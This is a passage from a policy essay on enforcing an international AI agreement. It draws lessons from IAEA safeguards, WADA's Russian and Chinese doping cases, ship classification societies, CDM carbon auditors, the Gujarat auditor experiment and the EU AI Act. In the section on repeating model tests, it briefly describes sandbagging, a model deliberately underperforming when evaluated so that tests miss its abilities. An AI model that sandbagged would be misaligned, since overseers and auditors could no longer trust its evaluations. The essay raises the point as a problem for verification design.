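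In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any place on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also go to other locations to resolve questions about the state's declarations. The state may limit what inspectors see to protect its secrets, for example by covering equipment, but it must still help them resolve their questions.

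Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and send the dust to a laboratory. Enrichment and plutonium separation leave microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, so these samples can reveal work that ended years ago. The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. More than 130 states have brought it into force, but Argentina and Brazil have not. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, accepted their four-party arrangement with ABACC and the IAEA as an alternative for some sensitive exports. This may be reasonable for two countries that watch each other closely, but ABACC's routine inspections concentrate on declared material, and inspecting declared material was not enough in Iraq.

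### How Russia corrupted two deputies at once

WADA is a private Swiss foundation that sets the world's anti-doping rules. It accredits laboratories and monitors the national agencies that collect athletes' samples and bring cases. If a national agency clears an athlete, WADA can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). An agency that breaks the rules can lose its compliant status, and its country may then be barred from hosting events or flying its flag at them.

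In December 2014 a German television documentary alleged systematic doping in Russian athletics. WADA appointed an independent commission, which confirmed widespread cheating in November 2015. Nine days later WADA declared the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) non-compliant and suspended the accreditation of the Moscow laboratory, the only accredited one in Russia. The British agency, UKAD, ran a testing programme for Russian athletes for part of the period that followed.

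The laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, made further allegations in May 2016, and WADA asked the law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) summarises his findings. When a first test suggested doping, an intermediary got the athlete's name from RUSADA and passed it to the deputy sports minister. If the deputy minister ordered the laboratory to "save" the athlete, it stopped the analysis and entered a negative result in WADA's database. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced the dirty urine with clean urine. McLaren concluded that the sports ministry directed the scheme with help from the security service.

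Russia's national anti-doping agency and its separately accredited laboratory should each have made it harder for the other to cheat, but the same ministry could give orders to both. Northland's regulator and its accredited auditors would offer just as little protection if the government could put pressure on all of them, so at least one of the bodies checking compliance has to be outside the country.

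In October 2017 an informant gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database, which contained suspicious initial test results that the laboratory had never reported. WADA then made access to the original data and stored samples a condition of RUSADA's reinstatement. Russian officials refused to hand over the samples because they were evidence in a criminal investigation. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA anyway, on condition that the data arrived by the end of the year. The Moscow Times' *Russia Banned for Two Years in Landmark CAS Ruling* (2020) calls the decision controversial.

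Russia missed the deadline, but WADA's team copied 23 terabytes of data in January 2019. Its forensic experts found that someone had deleted records, backdated files and replaced databases, and that some of the changes had happened while the team was in the building. According to Brooklyn Law School's *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes*, someone had also falsified messages to incriminate Rodchenkov. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant for the second time in December 2019 and proposed four years of penalties.

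RUSADA disputed this, so WADA had to bring the case before CAS, acting as "not the judge but the prosecutor", in its president's words. In December 2020 CAS unanimously found RUSADA non-compliant but cut the period to two years. Russian athletes could compete at the Olympics and world championships as neutrals, without their flag or anthem. *CAS Decision in the Arbitration WADA v. RUSADA* (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2020) explains that the arbitrators considered proportionality and wanted to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport. RUSADA had to pay $1.27 million towards WADA's investigation and a fine of at most $100,000, which is not much of a deterrent to a government.

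CAS also ruled on a deputy's responsibility for evidence outside its control. RUSADA denied responsibility for the altered data, and the laboratory was under the control of Russian criminal investigators. CAS held that this was no defence, because RUSADA was obliged to get authentic data to WADA, whoever had changed it. The rule can penalise an honest agency for its government's misconduct. But without it, a government could let one ministry destroy the evidence while the agency that had to provide it avoided liability.

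### Was the 2018 reinstatement a mistake?

WADA gave up its best leverage by granting reinstatement before it had the data. Its compliance committee had twice recommended against reinstatement while the data was outstanding, then changed its position after receiving a letter from the sports minister that CAS describes as less than an unconditional agreement. But nearly three years of exclusion had not produced the data, and WADA had it within four months of reinstatement. It also received 2,262 stored samples. eNCA reports more than 220 sanctions in connection with the Moscow data, so the evidence was useful even though it was damaged. WADA could probably have got the same result with less risk by offering reinstatement that would take effect on the day its experts authenticated the data.

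The two-year penalties ended in December 2022, but RUSADA remained non-compliant (Drug Free Sport NZ, *Russian anti-doping sanctions expire despite ongoing non-compliance*). A September 2022 audit had found that Russian sports law did not match WADA's rules. Russia changed the law in June 2026, according to Kommersant's *Спор WADA и РУСАДА завершится после урегулирования вопроса судебных расходов*. Another audit still has to take place, and WADA's president said in November that he could not send a team to Moscow while drones were landing there (Teodoreanu, 2026, *Scandalul dopajului din Rusia revine în atenție*). RUSADA's head has offered to hold the audit in Istanbul (Sport-Express, *РУСАДА будет добиваться восстановления статуса после завершения разбирательства в CAS*). Auditors there could question staff and read files, but could not see how the agency works from day to day.

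### The 23 Chinese swimmers

The Chinese case is more ambiguous. In early January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. The China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) told WADA in March. At the end of May it sent WADA a draft decision for comment, but WADA did not reply, according to the timeline in The Sports Examiner's *WADA investigator's report shows CHINADA did not follow the rules*. In June CHINADA cleared all the swimmers on the grounds that food at their hotel had been contaminated. WADA chose not to appeal, and the public learned of the case only in 2024.

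WADA then asked Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. He found no sign of bias towards China and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable (WADA, *Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine*, 2024). There was some scientific support for contamination. The amounts of trimetazidine were low, and most of the swimmers had tested negative before and after the competition. CHINADA (2024) welcomed the report as confirmation that this was a group contamination case and that nobody had interfered with WADA's review.

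USADA, the American agency, drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. It pointed to an expert's view that CHINADA had departed "significantly and fundamentally" from the required procedures, and complained that WADA had limited the investigation to two questions. WADA had also picked the investigator. Sportstar reports that Cottier did criticise WADA for not challenging CHINADA over the procedures it had skipped.

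The swimmers may well have eaten contaminated food, and WADA may have had little chance of winning an appeal. But CHINADA had investigated its own country's team, and by the time WADA reviewed the file, nobody else could collect fresh evidence from the hotel. WADA could have reduced the suspicion by sending its own investigators in March 2021. An AI agreement should require the central body to send its own investigators promptly whenever a national authority wants to clear one of its country's leading developers of a serious breach.

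WADA has been tougher in other contamination cases. The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive for a steroid in 2024, and an American tribunal accepted that it came from contaminated oxtail. USADA did not appeal, but WADA and World Athletics did, and CAS banned him for four years. Switzerland's highest court has since rejected his challenge (Zhang, 2026, *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld*). The case shows that a central body can correct a national authority when it has a right of appeal and uses it. It does not show that WADA treated China leniently, since the evidence was different.

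Swimming's international federation has responded to the distrust with more outside testing. Chinese swimmers at the December 2026 world championships had undergone an average of 11.4 tests that year, compared with 3.1 for all competitors (City News Service, *Chinese Swimmers Undergo 546 Doping Tests in 2026*, 2026). The International Testing Agency, an independent body, manages the programme.

From January 2027, WADA will also bar a host country's agency from planning tests or choosing which athletes to test at the Olympics and Paralympics. At the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy, 87% of doping control officers already came from outside the host country, up from 57% at the 2024 Games in France, according to ABC Color's *Las Agencias nacionales no participarán en los controles de los JJ. OO* (2026). The US government objects that the change would make the 2028 Los Angeles Games less trustworthy.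 It has also refused to pay its WADA dues, which WADA gave as its reason for not inviting American officials to a meeting on the proposals (Associated Press' *US drug czar blasts WADA, saying proposed changes could undermine clean sport* (2026)). In November WADA expressed concern about unpaid dues from the United States and Russia (Moskva 24's *WADA выразило обеспокоенность из-за неуплаты взносов Россией и США* (2026)). A central body for AI would be even more exposed to this kind of pressure if most of its money came from the two countries it most needed to watch.

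### Counting chips

Material accounting would work better for chips than for plutonium. Chips can be counted exactly and can carry serial numbers, so a state could not explain away missing chips as measurement error. If Northland starts the year with 10,000 chips, buys 2,000 and scraps 500, inspectors should find 11,500. They would also need to see the scrapped chips, or Northland could move working chips to a secret site and report them as scrapped.

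Inspectors from rival states could do this job, since a chip count reveals few secrets. They could check a random sample of racks, as the IAEA does with containers, and run a test calculation on the chips to detect fakes. Ansari argues that hardware for AI verification should follow the IAEA's standard of making tampering evident rather than impossible. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to look more closely, though it does not prove that Northland cheated.

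The Additional Protocol's wider declarations would also work for AI. States could declare orders for chips, cooling equipment and large power connections before a data centre opened. Inspectors would also need access to every building on a declared site, or Northland could hide work in the buildings they didn't visit, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. These measures would not find a facility in a place nobody suspected, which remains the hardest problem for any inspectorate.

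### Accounting for training runs

Inspectors could also try to match the computing time an operator reports against the total available. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator reports 4 million for approved training, 2 million for customers and 0.5 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 0.7 million unaccounted for. With H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, this is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training.

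However, Northland could report 2.7 million chip-hours for customers. Inspectors cannot check this figure as they would check a plutonium stock, which is still there to examine at the end of the year. Computation also leaves no trace like the particles that enrichment deposits on walls. Electricity meters offer some independent evidence, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

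Inspectors therefore need records made during the run and stored where the state cannot change them later. WADA's own database was little help in Russia because it held only the results that the Moscow laboratory had chosen to enter. WADA was able to compare the official version with the raw data because an informant gave it a copy. A central body for AI should not have to depend on finding an informant. Data centres could automatically send encrypted logs to a site abroad during a run, with the keys split between the host state and the central body. Northland could still falsify the logs at the source, but it would have to do so before it knew what inspectors would ask.

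Letting rival inspectors read these records would reveal the developer's methods. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a data centre that both sides have verified, where software could check sensitive records without showing them to either side. They judge that states cannot reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They do not expect the same for AI in weapons, where inspection would reveal too much.

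### Repeating model tests

A second laboratory can repeat a model test more easily than a drug test, because testing uses up a urine sample, whereas a developer can make any number of identical copies of a model. If Northland's institute reports that a model is safe, laboratories in two other countries could run the same tests on the same copy, provided Northland let it leave the country or gave them secure access.

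A dishonest state could run its own version of the Sochi scheme by submitting a safer model than the one it uses. Inspectors can detect this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's data that changes if anyone alters the model. They would have to take the fingerprint from the system in use, which Northland may not allow on a military network. The fingerprint also would not help if a model had learned to perform badly on purpose when tested, known as *sandbagging*, which Harack and colleagues list among the open challenges in model evaluation. Because a model might sandbag every test, which a urine sample cannot do, agreement between repeated tests is weaker evidence for AI than for doping.

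### Protecting informants

Informants matter more when physical evidence is scarce. Rodchenkov revealed a scheme that WADA's routine monitoring had missed, and he left Russia before speaking publicly. WADA now has a reporting channel called Speak Up!, which received 40 allegations about compliance with its rules in 2022, up from 32 in 2021 (WADA). An AI engineer who reported a secret training run would need at least as much protection, so the MIRI draft's offer of asylum looks sensible.

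Informants can also lie, or work for a rival government. The central body should be able to demand access to a site on the basis of a tip, but should not declare a violation without other evidence. The CAS ruling suggests a workable rule that a state's refusal to grant access is itself a breach. The central body could then withdraw the national authority's status without proving what was at the site.

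## Accredited private inspectors: ships, carbon credits and factory pollution

Most inspectors check ordinary companies, not governments that forge evidence. They often work for private firms, which the inspected company usually chooses and pays. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no market for outside audits in which the audited party did not hire the auditor. An AI agreement that used accredited auditors would probably start with the same arrangement. Shipping and carbon trading have relied on such auditors for years, and a randomised experiment in India tested how to make them more honest.

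### How private firms came to survey ships

Private ship surveyors are older than the treaties they now help to enforce. In 1760, insurers in London began a register of the condition of merchant ships, which became Lloyd's Register. The insurers originally paid for the register they used, but today the shipowner pays. Lloyd's Register and similar firms, called *classification societies*, write technical rules for hulls and machinery and certify ships that follow them. When governments agreed on regular safety surveys in the 20th century, the societies already had surveyors in ports around the world.

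Under the main shipping treaties, officers of a ship's flag state survey it, but the state may entrust the work to an organisation it recognises (IMO's *Recognized Organizations*). Almost every maritime administration delegates some or all of the work, according to training slides from TRACECA, a transport programme for Europe, the Caucasus and Asia. In the notation used earlier, the IMO is R, the flag state is I₁, the classification society it recognises is I₂ and the ship is T. Each flag state assesses the societies it wants to use, signs an agreement with them and sends the IMO a list. The IMO does not accredit the societies itself.

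IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), in force since January 2015, sets minimum criteria. A classification society may not design, build, own or maintain the ships it certifies, and it may not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue. It must audit each of its own offices at least once every three years. An outside certifier, accredited by a recognised accreditation body, must certify its quality system. If a ship has lost its class or is changing society for safety reasons, the new society must let the flag state decide whether the ship needs a full inspection before it issues new certificates.

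These rules for societies are sensible and mandatory, but the Code's chapter on how flag states should oversee the societies is only a recommendation. The IMO's guidance says that a flag state "should" have enough expert staff to supervise its societies and carry out extra surveys. A register that competes for shipowners on price has little reason to spend money on this.

### Ranking the inspectors

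Port authorities have partly filled the gap by publishing data on the societies. When port inspectors detain a ship, they record whether the society that certified it was responsible for the defect. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the port inspection group for Europe and the North Atlantic, reports 688 detentions in 2025. In around 100 of them, inspectors held a certifying body responsible for at least one defect.

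The group ranks every body whose ships have had at least 60 inspections in three years. It allows for chance by setting a limit on detentions above which a body gets a low rank:

limit = N × p + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × p × (1 − p)),

where N is the number of inspections and p is a benchmark detention rate of 2%. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections, so its limit was 5.46 + 0.5 + 3.8, or about 10. It had 11 detentions and received a low rank. The range for 2023 to 2025 was very wide:

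| Certifying body | Inspections | Detentions | Rate (%) | Limit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08 | 144 | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14 | 399 | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1 | 21 | Medium |
| Isthmus Bureau of Shipping | 214 | 7 | 3.3 | 8 | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0 | 10 | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 | Low |
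| "Other" (a catch-all category) | 342 | 35 | 10.2 | 12 | Low |

Of the 32 entries, 11 ranked high, 18 medium and three low. The ranks feed into each ship's risk profile, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU*. The societies also care about their reputations. PRS, the Polish register, advertises its high rank on its website.

The table identifies the worst inspectors well, but it is a limited measure of honesty. Careful owners may prefer strict societies and careless owners lenient ones, in which case part of the difference in detention rates comes from the clients. The rankings also respond slowly because they use three years of data. Paris MoU reports a rise in serious defects for which certifying bodies were responsible, and interprets it as a decline in the quality of some of those bodies, but the rankings have hardly changed. Some ships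 avoid inspection altogether by sailing past European coasts without calling at a port.

The method would work badly for AI auditors because they would do too few audits. Intermaritime Certification Services reached the high group with 78 inspections and no detentions. A body with a true detention rate of 2% would have a 21% chance of getting the same result by luck. An AI auditor might complete only 20 audits in three years. If each audit had a one in ten chance of being seriously wrong, there would be a 12% chance that independent checks of all 20 would find no serious errors because there were none to find. An AI agreement would therefore have to require close review of individual audits, because failure rates would take too long to become informative.

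### Carbon auditors under a UN board

In shipping, the flag state stands between the central body and the private inspector. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, had no such intermediary and is the closest precedent for a central body that deputises private auditors directly.

The CDM let companies in developing countries earn credits for projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions. Richer countries could buy the credits and count them towards their Kyoto targets. A private auditor had to approve each project's design before registration, and an auditor later had to verify how much the project had reduced emissions. For large projects, these normally had to be two different firms. The project's developer chose and paid the auditors.

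To become an auditor, a firm applied to the CDM's Executive Board, a UN body. An assessment team read the firm's procedures, visited its offices and examined its staff's work on real projects. A panel of experts reviewed the team's findings and recommended to the board whether to accredit the firm. Accreditation covered only the industries in which the firm had shown competence, and it expired after a few years. The board could order a spot check before then, and could review an individual project before issuing credits for it.

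The board used its power against some of the largest firms in the business. In November 2008 it suspended the Norwegian company DNV after a spot check found problems with staff qualifications and internal reviews. It suspended the Swiss company SGS in September 2009 and the German company TÜV SÜD in March 2010. All three got their accreditation back within months.

The suspensions show that a UN body can discipline a large company without help from the company's home state, but that it is hard to do so for long. A handful of firms handled much of the work, so when a firm was suspended, developers with projects under review had to wait or find another auditor. This gave the board a strong practical reason to readmit firms quickly, though the firms may also have fixed their problems.

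DNV has one of the best shipping records in the Paris table. The comparison with its carbon work is rough, because a different part of the company did that work more than a decade earlier. But it suggests that an auditor's good record under one set of rules and incentives is a poor guide to how it will behave under another.

### Why accurate measurements produced bad credits

Better auditors could not have solved the CDM's main problem. A project deserved credits only if its reductions were *additional*, meaning they would not have happened without the money from credits. Suppose a wind farm generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, each replacing electricity that would have released 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and receives 90,000 credits. If its owner would have built it anyway, the credits represent no extra reduction, even if the auditor read every meter correctly. A country that buys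 them can emit 90,000 tonnes more, so total emissions rise.

Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) examined this problem for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* and found that only 2% of projects had a high probability of producing additional reductions, according to the blog post *New study reveals that the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is not working* (2017). *Clean Development Mechanism*, a page by INFRAS, one of the institutes behind the study, says that about eight in ten certified projects between 2012 and 2020 would most probably have gone ahead without the CDM, and singles out wind and hydroelectric plants.

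Kuriyama and Koakutsu (2016), in *Quantitative Assessment of Certified Emission Reductions from Non-additional CDM projects*, found that most of the doubts in earlier research concerned the power sector. A wind farm illustrates why. If it sells electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour and credits at $5 each, credits provide about 7% of its revenue, but at $0.50 each they provide less than 1%. The developer can claim that this small addition made the project worthwhile, and the auditor has no reliable way to disprove it.

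The International Emissions Trading Association, a carbon industry group, objected to the study in a letter to Cames and Harthan, arguing that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had improved steadily (IETA (2017)). The CDM may well have improved and spread useful technology, but that would not make a non-additional credit valid. Öko-Institut's *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* argues that many of the flaws are inherent in crediting, because additionality is very uncertain and developers know more about their projects than regulators do.

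The Paris Agreement replaced the CDM with a new mechanism, which, as Carbon Mechanisms points out, is not simply the CDM under a new name. The mechanism has a new Supervisory Body, which also accredits private auditors. The new rules address the problem mainly by changing how credits are calculated. Developers must compare their emissions with a baseline stricter than business as usual, and a host country that authorises credits for use abroad must adjust its own accounts so that two countries do not claim the same reduction. However, the developer still selects and pays the auditor.

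An AI agreement could make the CDM's mistake if it asked auditors to certify something they cannot observe. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the required tests, whether the model passed, and whether the stored model is the one that was tested. An auditor would find it much harder to certify that "the risk is acceptable", because the risk depends on what people will do with the model after release. The central body should make any such judgement itself and use auditors to supply the facts.

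### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit by a private firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. Control plants in the experiment reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). At these prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

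Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and used a lottery to put 233 in a treatment group and 240 in a control group. The control plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers made four changes:

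- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

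Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

Auditors in the control group reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, the results were as follows:

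| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Treatment plants | 39% | 14% |

The control auditors reported 7% of plants above the particle limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings in the control group met the standard, while the auditors reported that about 84% did. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false reports of compliance. The treatment reduced that rate by 23 points, or about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20.

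Duflo and colleagues tested whether the results differed because better auditors had volunteered for the new system. They compared the reports of firms that worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at plants that had hired it directly. This is the experiment's most useful finding for the design of AI audits, because it suggests that an auditor's honesty can depend on who pays, so accreditation cannot sort auditors into honest and dishonest ones.

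A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower and air pollution 0.05 lower, though the difference in air pollution was not statistically significant. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would therefore be roughly 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

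The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator was most likely to act on honest audits of those plants. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and falls from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1%. They defend the original figure because other samples from those plants were also very dirty. About 30% of plants submitted no audit, with or without the new system. An AI agreement would need a separate penalty for developers that fail to submit an audit, because otherwise the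 worst offenders could avoid detection however good the auditors were.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### When leniency pays

The results fit a simple condition. An auditor that cares only about money will report honestly if

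G < p × L,

where G is the income it gains by being lenient, p is the chance that it gets caught, and L is what it loses if that happens. Suppose an AI auditor would lose a $200,000 contract by failing a model, and there is a 2% chance that anyone would discover a false pass. The loss must then exceed $200,000 ÷ 0.02 = $10 million.

Many auditors do not have $10 million to lose. If a small laboratory's whole business is worth $3 million, the harshest commercial penalty is closing it down, so p has to be above 6.7%. Legal liability could raise the loss, but only up to what the company can pay.

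A back-check can miss a false report. Suppose the central body back-checks 20% of audits, a back-check exposes a false report 80% of the time, and the central body withdraws the auditor's accreditation in half of those cases. Then p is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8%. The $3 million laboratory would expect to lose $240,000 by lying, slightly more than the $200,000 it would gain. If the central body became reluctant to withdraw accreditation and did so in only a quarter of cases, the expected loss would fall to $120,000, less than the gain.

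Reducing G may be easier. If a central pool pays for the audit and the developer cannot choose the next auditor, most of the $200,000 is no longer at stake. Suppose $20,000 remains because the auditor hopes to sell the developer consulting work later. Even with a 2% chance of detection, a $1 million loss is then enough to deter the auditor. Banning auditors from selling other services to developers they audit would reduce G further.

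In Gujarat, the researchers changed all three terms at once. Assignment and central payment reduced G, the back-checks raised p, and higher fees may have raised L by giving auditors more to lose. The effect on L was probably small, because auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but those that had previously taken no measurements had to spend about 26,000 more to take proper ones. The sample was too small to test each change separately. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since reported pollution in the treatment group jumped as soon as the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

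The condition leaves out how much more a clean report could be worth to a frontier AI developer than to a textile plant. A developer might lose hundreds of millions of dollars if an audit delayed a major release, so it could afford to offer an auditor, or one of the auditor's employees, far more than the value of the contract. Pooled fees would not stop such a bribe. The agreement would also need criminal penalties for offering or accepting one, and more than one person should have to sign each report.

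### Paying and assigning auditors when there are few

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second. Frontier AI may have only a handful of organisations that can test for the most dangerous capabilities, and not many more clients for them to audit.

Pooled fees do not require many auditors. Developers could pay a levy to the central body, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and the central body would pay the auditors. Without a pool, auditors would struggle to follow even shipping's rule against depending on one client. If three auditors shared eight developers equally, each developer would provide about 38% of its auditor's income. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies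 probably had more business at stake.

A pool would make auditors dependent on the central body instead. They might learn to avoid findings that embarrass its most powerful members. Multi-year contracts would give auditors some protection if the central body could end them only for poor work and had to publish its reasons.

Random assignment is still useful with three auditors, because its main purpose is to stop a developer from dismissing an auditor it dislikes. But a lottery among so few is easy to predict. If one auditor has a conflict of interest, only two remain, and a developer could try to win favor with both. Repeatedly assigning new auditors to a complicated client is also expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than one year where auditors have to learn a client's systems, as they would with AI developers.

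Rotation looks like the weakest remedy on its own. Gujarat's rules already included a three-year limit when auditors were misreporting nearly a third of readings as compliant. A plant that has to change auditors can choose another lenient one. If there were only three AI auditors, each serving a three-year term, the first would return after six years and would have reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Rotation would be more useful if the central body chose the auditor, since a new one might notice what the last had missed or hidden.

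Back-checks are the hardest remedy to staff. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were qualified to audit a more polluting class of plants but could not audit the plants they back-checked, so they had no business to gain by being lenient. If three AI auditors checked one another, each would have a reason to be lenient because the others would later check its work. The agreement should reserve at least one qualified team for back-checks, either at the central body or in a public institute outside the developer's home state. This would occupy scarce experts, but a back-check need not repeat the whole audit.

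AI tests have an advantage here because one audit can produce hundreds of separate results. Suppose an auditor reports that a model completed 30% of 1,000 hacking tasks, when the true figure is 40%. A back-checker could rerun 200 tasks chosen at random. Chance would typically move the result by about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of ten points would usually be too large to attribute to chance. But rerunning the tasks with the same prompts would not expose an auditor that had deliberately used weak ones, so the back-checker should also be free to use its own.

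Another method would need very few auditors and no second laboratory. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The central body could plant a dangerous ability in a model, give the model to auditors, and check whether they reported it. This would test competence as well as honesty. A real developer would have to help disguise the exercise, because an auditor that recognised it would behave better than usual.

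None of these remedies solves the problem the CDM board faced when it suspended its largest firms. If there are only three auditors and one loses its accreditation, a third of the capacity disappears and releases that depend on an audit have to wait. Developers and their governments would press for quick reinstatement, and auditors would know this. The central body could instead bar a failing auditor from new assignments, let it finish current ones under supervision, and move its share of the pooled fees to the other auditors so they could hire its staff.

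## National AI regulators and institutes as enforcers

A central fund can pay auditors, but normally only a state can force a developer to give them access. An AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on the national bodies that exist when it takes effect. To enforce the agreement well, a national body needs the legal power to demand evidence and stop a release, staff who can test a frontier model, enough independence to act against its own country's developers, and access to their models. No existing body does well on all four. The ratings below are rough judgements.

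| Body | Legal power | Technical skill | Independence | Access to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Strong | Good, but few staff | Fairly high | Compulsory for models on the EU market |
| National authorities in the EU | Strong over AI products, none over general-purpose models | Mostly in other fields | Varies | Compulsory for AI products |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | High | Part of a ministry | Voluntary |
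| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Fairly high | Part of a ministry | Voluntary |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Strong | Mostly in content control | Low | Compulsory for public services |

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most complete working example of divided enforcement. Through its AI Office, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, while national authorities supervise most products that use AI (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service). If a company builds a program on GPT-5 to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the program.

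The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyber attacks and biological or nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

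The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and, if these do not show whether the model complies, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Because the Commission appoints the experts, a developer cannot choose its own the way companies could under the UN's carbon scheme. The Commission does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before fining its developer for refusing access. It can also restrict the model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

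The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. National authorities can impose fines of up to 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

On 1 September, the AI Office used its new powers to send information requests on safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). If a thorough review of one company takes four people three months, 36 people can do 36 reviews a year, which would cover each company about once and leave nobody to test new models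 or investigate incidents. In an open letter, eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the unit's staff to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026).

### National authorities and notified bodies

The Act calls the main national enforcers *market surveillance authorities*. They can monitor AI products remotely, inspect data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone can complain to them, and they report to the Commission every year.

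Most of these authorities know some other field better than AI. A June 2026 tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, shows that ten of the 27 member states had chosen, or were expected to choose, a telecoms or network regulator as their main authority. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency. Cyprus gave all the work to one commissioner, while Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies. Existing regulators make sense for a law about products, since a medicines agency will understand a diagnostic device better than a new AI agency would, but few of them could evaluate a frontier model.

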